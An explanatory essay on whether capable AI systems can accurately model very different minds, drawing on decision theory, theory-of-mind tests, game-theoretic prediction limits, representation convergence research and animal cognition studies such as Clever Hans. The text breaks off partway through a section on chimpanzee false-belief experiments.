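# Can capable AI accurately model minds very different from its own?

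## What it means to model another mind

Modeling another mind means predicting what it will do, or inferring what it wants and believes from what it has done. People do this with one another, and AI systems now do it with people and with other AI systems. It is not obvious that a system gets better at this just by becoming more capable, especially when the other mind works differently from its own.

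Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or an even chance of $100, and takes the $45. One observer has to predict that choice beforehand, while another sees it and has to work out what it reveals about the person. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) provides terms for what each observer needs. A forward model predicts what someone will do from their goals and beliefs, and an inverse model infers the goals and beliefs from what they did.

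The simplest forward model for gambles assumes that people maximise expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50 and the sure sum's is $45, so an observer using this model predicts that the person will choose the gamble. That prediction is wrong for this person and would be wrong for many others. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and a range of sure sums. The median student valued an even chance of $100 at $36, so at least 13 of the 25 would have taken $45.

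A machine that always picked the larger expected value would earn more than those students over a long run of such choices, but it would predict their choices badly if it used its own rule to do so. Doing a task well and predicting how another mind will do it are separate abilities, so a high score on the task does not show whether a machine can make such predictions.

Interpreting the choice is harder. The person may dislike risk, owe $40 by tonight, suspect that the coin is bent, or have pressed the wrong button. An observer's explanation depends on the forward model they start from. Someone who assumes that people always maximise expected value must conclude that this person put the chance of winning below 45 per cent, because only then is $45 more than the bet's expected value. The noisy-rational, or Boltzmann, model allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose better options more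 often than worse ones, and a single parameter sets how reliably they do so.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains that psychologists usually use Bayes' rule to run such a model in reverse. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation and reweights it by how likely that explanation made the choice. Suppose the person initially seemed equally likely to be cautious or bold, and that cautious people take the $45 nine times in ten and bold people three times in ten. After the person takes it, the odds are three to one for cautious. If bold people in fact take it six times in ten, the odds should be only three to two. Value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do or say instead of from a specification written in advance, depends on such inferences, so a mistake in the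 forward model leads the system to misjudge what people want.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Psychologists use "theory of mind", or "mentalising", to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict what they do. The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and had her choose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. By their definition, anyone who attributes mental states to themselves and to other individuals has a theory of mind. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions.

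Their definition covered the minds of other species from the start, but it did not require accuracy, which means an observer can have a theory of mind and be wrong about nearly everyone. They thought it was too hard, for the time being, to test whether the chimpanzee infers the right states on the right occasions, so they asked only whether she infers any at all.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the question about chimpanzees soon became one about children, though primatologists later returned to it. The best-known test for children is the false-belief test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave it its standard form in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapting a puppet play by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner. The experimenter shows the child two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne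 moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket has predicted Sally's action from what she believes, rather than from where the marble is, as a child who points to the box has done.

Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without considering what Sally believes. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who gets either wrong has lost track of the story, so their answer about Sally means little. The experimenter then repeats the scene, but moves the marble to the experimenter's own pocket. This distinguishes a child who answers with the marble's true location from one who points at the box out of habit.

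Even so, the test measures more than theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, work out what Sally could not have seen, and remember both places. A child who struggles with any one of these may fail. Passing is also ambiguous, which matters now that researchers give the test to language models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare the test with the mirror test, in which touching a red dot on its own forehead counts as evidence that an animal recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to pass the mirror test by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, but that would not be evidence of self-recognition.

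### Simulation and theory

On one classic account, people predict one another by simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to guess his opponent's next move. He imagines being in her place, decides what he would do with the beliefs and aims he thinks she has, and attributes that decision to her instead of acting on it. He doesn't need general knowledge of how people decide, because he uses his own decision-making as a model of hers.

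The rival account is that people apply a theory, a body of mostly unstated rules that they could not put into words and that link what others see, want and believe to what they do. One such rule is that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide on that action if nothing interferes. Some psychologists think children learn these rules much as scientists do, by forming and testing hypotheses, while others think the core is innate. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference between theory and simulation with a comparison from the philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, one can calculate from aerodynamics or build a model of the aeroplane and run it. In simulation, the predictor's own mind is the model. To predict someone's choice between the $45 and the gamble, a person using simulation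 asks "what would I take?", while a person using a theory recalls that people tend to prefer a sure gain. Many researchers now think that people do some of both.

The methods will often agree when two people are similar, but they give different answers when the other mind is of a different kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against simulation in 1987 with the example of a suspension bridge. If he pretends to be the bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, all that comes to mind is what he already knows about bridges. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who defended simulation, agreed that one needs a theory of a radically different system to guide a simulation of it, and that running one's own process is enough only when the system is relevantly similar. Premack and Woodruff had come close to this point in a footnote, where they noted that asking what one would do as a three-year-old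 requires knowing what a three-year-old knows, which already looks like theory of mind.

Simulation is an easy way to model another mind only when the two minds are alike in the relevant way. Defenders of the account stress that the simulator doesn't need to know about this likeness for simulation to work. But when the likeness is missing, the simulation still produces an answer, with no warning to the simulator.

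Attempts to model another mind often result in projection, which means predicting that mind by assuming it works like one's own. Anthropomorphism is the projection of human traits. The simulation account implies some projection even among people, because it takes effort to hold back one's own preferences while imagining someone else's. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes the principle that a machine with no evidence about another agent should begin by simulating it with its own thinking process. This seems a reasonable first guess if the agent is similar. If the agent is very different, the method is projection by design, and its accuracy depends on how quickly the machine corrects the guess using later evidence.

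Premack and Woodruff devised a simple way to tell theory of mind from what they called empathy, which is to change the actor and see whether the observer's prediction changes. If an observer predicts the same choice for a nervous saver, a professional gambler and a computer program, it is probably reporting what it would do itself.

### What a very different architecture is

Architecture here means the hardware a mind runs on, the way it computes, and the process that shaped it, whether evolution, upbringing or training. Two minds can match in one of these and differ in another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. A brain and a computer can both parse a sentence despite being made of different materials. Two people differ mainly in upbringing, while two language models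 from rival companies usually share a basic design and much of their training text. A person and a language model differ in all three parts of architecture, but the model's training on human writing greatly complicates the comparison.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers, adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding text, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training changes billions of internal settings to improve these predictions over enormous quantities of writing. This produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, have human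 raters judge its outputs, and reinforce the kind the raters prefer. They often train it further to solve problems by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

The stage of training matters for predicting people. A base model is trained only to continue text written by many different people. Post-training gives the model its own manner and a habit of answering well. If asked what a stranger will do with the $45, the same network might respond differently before and after post-training, or with and without a chain of thought, so evidence about one stage may not apply to another.

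A model trained on human writing is close to people in one respect, because that writing records people's choices and their reasons and excuses for them. But the record is not faithful. Liu and colleagues observe that books, articles and blog posts go through rounds of editing that remove mistakes and fallacies, which may lead a model to represent people's behavior as tidier than it is.

In other respects the model is very different from a person. It has no body and had no childhood. A model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it has to learn from words that a person holding one can see what is inside. Many of the strongest models now also take in images and sound, which narrows that particular gap. Knowing a model's design does not settle how similar it is to a person. Engineers understand the chips and can write down every multiplication, but as Keller and Eisenmann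 stress, they cannot tell from this what procedure the trained network has learned.

### Four standards of accuracy

An observer who claims to have an accurate model of the person with the $45 could mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The least demanding standard is accuracy about the average of a group. If 70 per cent of people take the sure sum and the observer predicts 70 per cent, the prediction is exactly right. Much of the available data can test only this kind of accuracy. For example, Liu and colleagues use a collection of some 13,000 choice problems that gives the share of answers for each gamble but no personal details about the people who answered.

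Predicting one person's choice is harder than predicting how a group will divide. An observer who knows only that 70 per cent of people choose the sure sum does best by predicting that choice every time, and will be wrong about three people in ten. People are also inconsistent. When Tversky and Kahneman gave their students some of the same gambles again on another day, the correlation between the two sets of valuations averaged only 0.55. Since a person's own earlier answer is only a moderate guide to the later one, an outside observer should not be expected to predict perfectly.

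A model of another mind should also predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In a reversed version of the $45 case, a person must either lose $45 for certain or accept an even chance of losing $100. An observer who had learned from the original case that people avoid gambles would predict the sure loss. But the median student rated the gamble as equivalent to losing $42, so at least half would rather gamble. Ho and Griffiths describe the study of human decisions as a long alternation between theories of rational choice, which apply to any situation but are often wrong, and lists of habits and biases, which fit the situations that produced them but give little guidance elsewhere. For a model of an unfamiliar kind of mind, predicting behaviour in new situations is the harder standard to meet, because there will be few past cases to draw on.

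All of these concern fidelity, which is how closely predicted or simulated behaviour matches the real behaviour of the mind in question. The remaining standard is whether the observer is right about the inner state behind the behaviour. Hu and colleagues give the example of two people who arrive at the same products, one by multiplying and the other by reading the answers off a table. They ask whether a language model that matches people's answers about Sally also reaches them as people do. An observer can likewise predict a mind's behaviour correctly but be wrong about what goes on in it. Someone who thinks the table-reader is multiplying will predict every answer correctly until a number comes up that is not in the table.

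Inner states are also the hardest thing to check. In the false-belief test, the experimenter knows what Sally believes because the experimenter wrote the story, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the person with the $45. An assistant that attributed the choice to caution might recommend safe investments for years, when the person had only wanted $40 by that evening.

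## Theoretical arguments for and against accurate modelling

### Predicting text by predicting its authors

Much of a base model's training text consists of people describing what they did and why, so the model can predict the next word better by inferring who is writing and what they have in mind. This is the most direct reason to expect more capable language models to model people better. The argument assumes that knowing about the author reduces prediction error and that training finds such improvements where they exist.

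Training discourages a model from projecting its own way of choosing onto others, and rewards attention to the individual writer. Developers usually penalise a model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that come next in a text. Suppose many people write about choosing between $45 and a 50 per cent chance of $100, and 70 per cent say they took the $45. A model that assumes everyone maximises expected value, and so gives the gamble a probability of 90 per cent, incurs an average penalty of about 1.64. The penalty drops to about 0.61 if the model gives the gamble 30 per cent, and drops further if it can tell from earlier pages which writers are cautious.

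The reward may be small, however. If only one word in a thousand depends on what the writer wanted, the same improvement lowers the average penalty by about 0.001 per word. Training could improve a model's grammar and general knowledge for a long time before it much improved the model's understanding of anyone's attitude to risk.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay about OpenAI's GPT language models, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that this kind of training does not limit a system to the intelligence of the people who wrote the text. He imagines a list on the internet of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a system predicting the primes has to factor the number, which is far harder. Similarly, a person may spend an hour writing a rap battle that the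 model has to predict as it goes along.

Yudkowsky argues that someone who can predict which mistakes you will make could play you on stage, mistakes included, without being error-prone herself. So predicting a mind does not require resembling it. If he is right, a difference in architecture does not in principle prevent a system from modelling a mind accurately, and a system that writes convincingly like a person may still think very differently from one.

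Readers who replied to the essay mostly accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but some argued that this doesn't show that a given system will improve that far. The lowest possible error on a task is weak evidence of the error that a particular network, with its limited size and particular design, will reach. Predicting internet text well enough to hold a conversation may be no harder than being a person, even though predicting it perfectly is harder. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will obviously not learn to factor large numbers, although any list of products and their prime factors in its training text rewards it for doing so. It may likewise fail to learn some facts about people that would improve its predictions.

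Writers also disagree about what the trained network does when it predicts. One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends a rival description by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who calls such models simulators because people can run them forward, one predicted word at a time, to produce a character's behaviour. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people give too much weight to the training task. An AI predicts the next token, he writes, on the same level that a person predicts the next piece of sensory data. On this view, knowing what a system was rewarded for does not reveal the procedure it uses, and the actress might be working from a theory of you or from something closer to an impersonation.

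### Empathic inference

Long before GPT, Yudkowsky argued that machines could escape a limit on how people understand one another. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he observes that the only minds our ancestors had to model in detail worked more or less like their own. People therefore evolved to predict others by configuring their own brains to imitate them, which he calls empathic inference. For example, you can predict what an angry person will do by simulating some of that anger in your own brain, without knowing how the brain works.

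Yudkowsky takes the simulation account from the previous section further. He thinks people have no practical alternative to simulating other minds, because a brain is so complex that working it out from the outside, as one might work out gravity or a car, would take scientists lifetimes. Simulation also fails when the other mind has parts that the observer's brain cannot imitate. For example, you can try to imagine an alien that grew up in a universe with four spatial dimensions, but you cannot reconfigure your visual cortex to see as it does.

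In *Sympathetic Minds*, another essay on the site, he argues that an AI would not have to work this way. It could build a separate model of a person, perhaps running quite different algorithms from its own, and treat it as a hypothesis like any other. "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes," he writes. The argument is that people model unlike minds badly because they depend on empathic inference, so a capable machine that does not depend on it could model such minds well.

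The argument shows that accurate modelling is possible for some machine, but not how much capability and evidence it would take. If a brain is as hard to work out from the outside as Yudkowsky says, an AI without a similar brain has to solve that hard problem, because it can't use its own brain as a model of a person's. It does have the advantage of being able to read far more about people than any person can.

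His own example of an alien process is natural selection, which builds complex machines without having any emotions. Biologists eventually learned to predict it without putting themselves in its place, but by his account that took a long academic fight, overwhelming experimental evidence and clear mathematics. Natural selection is also presumably much simpler than a person.

It is also unclear how far current systems have the freedom he describes. He had in mind software that moves computing resources between separate programs, for example by shutting down vision when the lights go out. A language model uses the same network to solve problems and to predict how others will solve them, so one task could interfere with the other.

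### Do different learners converge on the same concepts?

An AI would find it easier to model human minds if it shared the concepts people use. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most capable learners will settle on similar concepts because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others. For example, someone predicting the behaviour of gas in a sealed flask will do well to track its temperature and pressure rather than every molecule. If the hypothesis is right, and people and machines face the same world, a capable AI should find human concepts fairly easy to learn.

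In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related, measurable idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation here is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input. They hypothesized that representations become more alike as networks become more capable, even between image and text networks, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality.

Researchers compare two networks by how each relates one input to another, because the networks' internal numbers are not directly comparable. They might give 1,001 photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model, list the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each network, and count how many neighbours match. If the networks had nothing in common, the expected overlap would be 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

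Other scores compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size inflates these scores. The similarity that arises by chance grows with the width of the networks relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match, since two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304. Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the pairing of inputs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level. The trend towards similarity in the whole pattern then largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

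This has not settled the matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the conflicting scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, even between machines and the human brain, "already overwhelming", but notes that the measures are inconsistent.

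The most troubling result for modelling minds comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. On one global score, untrained networks with random settings were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity probably comes from a shared design, which people don't have. The models seem to represent problems similarly but respond to them differently, and an observer would need to predict the responses.

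Research on convergence has also concentrated on still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that little work has examined whether networks come to represent the effects of actions in similar ways. Brain recordings would test more directly whether convergence extends to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains share the same ideal representation, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle images as well as text should match brain activity more closely.

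*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. This objection matters less for modelling minds, because an AI could benefit from sharing people's concepts whether or not those concepts are true. The larger problem is that shared concepts are not enough for accurate modelling. Two people can have exactly the same concepts of $45, a coin and a fair chance, and still make different choices about the same bet.

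In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) doubts that the concepts will be shared at all. He argues from affordances, the possibilities for perception and action that an environment offers a particular agent. Because artificial agents with general intelligence will have very different affordances from ours, he expects that they typically will not share our framework for representing the world, any more than other animals do. His conclusion seems more plausible for a robot that learned from its own sensors than for a model that learned from human writing.

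### Capability without insight into others

Training improves whatever lowers the penalty or earns the reward. A system can produce a valid proof, or a program that passes its tests, without predicting what a confused beginner would have written. So if developers make a system more capable mainly by rewarding correct answers, its ability to model people may not improve, or may even get worse as training overwrites what the base model had learned. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay makes the related point that the question of what pure text prediction would produce had become academic by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data, human ratings and other methods.

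The weak premise is that abilities don't transfer beyond the domain they were trained in. A system that gets better at weighing evidence about molecules might also get better at weighing evidence about people, and so far nothing in the theory rules that out. Some post-training even directly rewards modelling people. When human raters judge a model's answers, the model gets more reward if it anticipates what they like, although this doesn't make it good at modelling everyone.

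The argument's implications depend on how well a mind is documented. People who write a lot have left an enormous record, and predictive training rewards a model for predicting them accurately. A newly released AI system has left almost no record, and the written record of octopuses comes entirely from people. A very capable system could therefore have an accurate model of novelists, a mediocre one of people who never post anything, and a poor one of its own successor.

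Another worry is projection, because a machine that starts from its own way of reasoning, as in Cuzzolin's default, may predict people less accurately as it improves. A system that is weak at arithmetic and a tired student may both get a long multiplication wrong, though in different ways. A strong system will get it right and, unless it deliberately sets its own answer aside, will predict that the student will too.

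This could make a more capable AI worse at prediction, though the actress example shows that it need not. A predictor can have the right answer and still correctly predict that you will get it wrong. Whether a network keeps its own answer separate from its prediction of yours is an empirical question, and probably depends on how often training rewarded it for doing so.

### Two players who try to predict each other

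The remaining argument against accurate modelling would hold even for a perfect reasoner. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, Bob pays Alice a dollar, and if they differ, she pays him one. Suppose Alice predicts that Bob will play heads, and so plays heads. If Bob has predicted that, he plays tails, and her prediction is wrong. Whatever moves they make, one of them loses, and the loser would have switched if they had predicted the other's move. So Alice and Bob cannot both predict each other's moves perfectly.

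The players can still predict each other's probabilities. If each picks heads at random half the time, each can correctly forecast fifty-fifty. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. But if Alice thinks the other player has even a 51 per cent chance of picking heads, playing heads would win her two cents on average, and she should play it every time.

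*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which players who begin with only guesses about each other learn to predict each other's future play accurately in the long run. The players repeat a game endlessly, know their own payoffs, maximise expected payoff and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The crucial condition, called the "grain of truth", is that each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

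The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each believes that the other chooses moves by tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. After almost any run of play, one move will look slightly better to each of them, and each will play that move for certain. Neither is tossing a coin, so each started with beliefs that ruled out how the other actually plays. The economist John Nachbar argued that this kind of failure is hard to avoid in such games.

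The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to an opponent whose strategy is an unknown member of the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example of a small class that contains its own best responses. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, the class contains every rule of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever". The best response to an opponent following an unknown rule of this form is another such rule. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the class. They remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents that are part of each other's environment cannot both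 meet this requirement.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result that holds whatever the players initially believe. They replace the dollar prize with treats: an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. Suppose Bob has alternated between heads and tails for ten rounds, and tails appears to be next. Alice plays tails to match him, but a good predictor in Bob's position would foresee this and play heads.

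Randomising would break the loop, but a perfectly rational player randomises only when both moves are worth exactly the same. Suppose the play so far leads Bob to give Alice a 12.7 per cent chance of playing heads. He is indifferent only if his preferences among the four treats make his two moves equally good at exactly that probability. Those preferences could have fallen anywhere in a continuous range, and only a finite number of forecasts are possible at that point in the game, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore make definite moves, and at least one of them has predicted badly.

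That reasoning covers players who care only about the current round. The full theorem extends it to players who look ahead, for matching pennies and similar games whose payoffs vary slightly at random. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. Foster and Young state in the published version that prediction fails "a positive fraction of the time", a weaker claim than the "almost every time period" in an earlier draft.

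The proof assumes perfect rationality, private tastes, and players who learn only from each other's moves. It does not apply to noisy-rational people, because they already randomise. It also does not rule out a spectator finding regularities in the play. For example, if each player in matching pennies responds to how often the other has made each move, their average play approaches the equilibrium, even though they keep misjudging each other from round to round.

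If Alice's program predicts Bob by running his program, and his does the same with hers, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by letting both programs consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask which output it will probably give, 1 or 0, and then give the other one. In that case, the oracle avoids a contradiction by giving each answer at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the rules allow either answer.

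With such an oracle, the class of strategies includes every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out and the best responses to beliefs about the class. No computer can run the oracle exactly, but a program can produce ever closer approximations, without indicating how close each one is. When the players do not know the game either, ideal Bayesian players may still fail to learn because they avoid risky experiments. Leike and colleagues proved that players converge to near-equilibrium play if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while, and then picking again.

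In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. They also explain why their solution does not contradict Foster and Young. Their setting does not allow arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs, and the oracle can make the values of two moves exactly equal. The solution requires all players to consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They speculate that this requirement might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, but it is least suited to minds with very different architectures.

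These limits apply when opponents predict each other. If Alice and Bob both won by matching, a prediction of heads would be a good reason to play heads. A machine that forecasts who will take the $45 without revealing the forecast creates no loop.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw a limit that applies even when only one side is predicting: an author cannot work out exactly what a much more intelligent character would do. In chess, if you could name every move a far stronger player was going to make, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. Yet you can be almost certain that the stronger player will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

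This limits what people can know about more capable systems, and what a weaker AI can know about a stronger one. It does not follow that a more capable mind can predict a less capable one. For example, a grandmaster can't work out which of five bad moves a beginner will choose just from knowing the best move.

### What the arguments predict

If good models of people come from predictive training, their accuracy should improve as base models improve, and should be higher for kinds of people who have written a great deal. If rewarding correct answers interferes with this modelling, a system could become much better at mathematics while its forecasts of the $45 choice stay the same or get worse. Comparing the same network before and after post-training would help separate the effects of predictive training from those of the rewards.

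If a system predicts people by projection, its errors should lean towards what it would choose itself. This bias should grow as the system's choices differ more from people's. A machine that modelled others as Yudkowsky imagines would not show this bias, and given equal evidence, it would predict an unfamiliar kind of mind about as well as one like its own.

According to the convergence hypothesis, more capable systems will sort situations more as people do, but they could still be poor at forecasting what people then decide. The results on mutual prediction imply that prediction is difficult mainly when two opponents adapt to each other, and much less so when one is fixed or unaware. If Vinge is right, a weaker observer of a stronger system should be noticeably better at predicting whether it will succeed than how.

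## How well people model animals, other people and machines

People have predicted the behavior of animals for as long as they have hunted and herded them, and more recently that of machines. Psychologists have checked many of these predictions, which provides a long record of one capable kind of mind trying to model others that work differently. If capability alone were enough to model a different mind accurately, people who know animals well would seldom be badly wrong about what an animal is thinking.

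### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. If von Osten said that the eighth of the month was a Tuesday and asked for the date of the following Friday, Hans tapped eleven times. Hans also seemed to calculate with fractions, tell the time and read German. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet, a cavalry officer, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for tricks and found none.

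The commission passed the case to Oskar Pfungst, an assistant to the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Pfungst sent the spectators away, had other people ask the questions, used blinders to block Hans's view of the questioner, and included questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Hans still did well with strangers, so von Osten was not cheating. But Hans got 50 of 56 answers right (89 per cent) when he could see the questioner, and only 2 of 35 (6 per cent) when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

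Pfungst then studied the questioners. Without knowing it, they grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last one, which signaled Hans to stop. When Pfungst took the horse's place and tapped while volunteers concentrated on a number, he often saw their heads jerk slightly upward as he reached it. Even after he understood the signals, he could not stop giving them himself.

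Von Osten's model of Hans predicted the horse's behaviour very well. Someone who believed that Hans could calculate and someone who knew that he was watching people would both have correctly predicted eleven taps. Von Osten was wrong about the inner state behind the behaviour, like the observer who thinks a person is multiplying when they are reading from a table. His mistake affected predictions only in situations that hardly ever came up at a show, such as when nobody in sight knew the answer. Nearly all of his years of experience with Hans fitted both explanations.

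The horse Clever Hans could tell from a person's posture when to stop tapping his hoof, presumably without any idea of what the person was thinking about. An animal can evidently respond very accurately to a very different mind while understanding little of it.

Some critics point out that Pfungst never deliberately gave the signals at the wrong moment to make Hans answer incorrectly, which would have tested his explanation more directly. Von Osten never accepted the findings and kept exhibiting the horse. Researchers now also use the name "Clever Hans effect" when AI systems reach right answers through unintended shortcuts.

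### The guilty look

Many dog owners think they can tell when a dog has done something wrong because it looks away, drops its tail or slinks off, much like an ashamed child. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this belief with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then told the owner whether the dog had eaten it, but not always truthfully, so some owners scolded an obedient dog and others gave a disobedient one a friendly greeting.

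The dogs that had eaten the treat looked no guiltier than the dogs that had not. Dogs showed the guilty look more when their owners scolded them, and scolding had the strongest effect on dogs that had obeyed. In a follow-up experiment published in 2012, the ethologist Julie Hecht and two colleagues found that owners could not tell from their dog's behaviour alone whether it had eaten the food in their absence.

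Owners who infer a misdeed from a dog's guilty look are using an inverse model. By Bayes' rule, the look supports their conclusion only if it is more common after misdeeds than at other times. Suppose a dog shows the look at six in ten homecomings, whether or not it has eaten the food. Seeing the look should then not change the owner's estimate of the odds that the dog ate it.

At home, though, owners usually scold a dog after finding a chewed shoe, so the guilty look and the misdeed occur together, and each incident seems to confirm the owner's belief. Horowitz could separate the two because she had misled some of the owners. Her experiment shows only that the look is poor evidence of guilt, not that dogs never feel it.

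### How much mind to assume

In 1894, ten years before the commission examined Hans, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against this kind of anthropomorphism. Morgan's canon holds that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him first lift the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then take weeks of further attempts to do it smoothly. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood how latches work.

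The canon guards against one mistake but risks the opposite one, which the primatologist Frans de Waal named "anthropodenial" in the 1990s. The word means blindness to humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in people. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are at work. Otherwise, evolution must have found two different ways to produce the same behaviour in a fairly short time. When a chimpanzee puts an arm round the loser of a fight, calling this consolation takes fewer assumptions than inventing a special chimpanzee mechanism for it.

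Morgan and de Waal both told observers what to assume until they have better evidence. De Waal's argument is strong for chimpanzees and weak for octopuses, whose last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago. It does not apply to machines, which share no ancestor with us. Neither rule would have been enough to explain Hans. A follower of Morgan would have doubted that the horse could do arithmetic, but would still have needed the blinders to find out what it was responding to.

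### Chimpanzees and false beliefs

Research on chimpanzees has involved two levels of modeling, because researchers have been trying to model how an animal models others. Premack and Woodruff thought that a chimpanzee named Sarah chose the right photographs because she understood what the actor wanted. Critics replied that she might simply have picked objects that usually go together.

In the 1990s Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees preferred someone facing them to one with her back turned, but they begged about as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see. A few years later, Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a high-ranking one. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food its rival could not see.

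Povinelli did not accept that this showed an understanding of seeing. The low-ranking chimpanzee might be following a rule such as "food is safe if no dominant animal has faced it", which predicts the same choices without any idea of what others see or know. The objection is hard to answer because an ape can only work out what others see from visible cues, such as which way they are facing, and a rule could always use those cues directly.

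A false-belief test seemed more demanding, but the Sally-Anne version requires the subject to answer a question. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes alternatives in which subjects respond with an action, such as fetching an object, or watch while researchers record their gaze. For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) recorded the gaze of 15 bonobos, 19 chimpanzees and 7 orangutans. In one of their films, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks, and then goes away. While he is gone, the costumed figure leaves. Before the man searched, apes of all three species tended to look at the place where he would wrongly expect to find what he was after, although the apes knew that it was no longer there.

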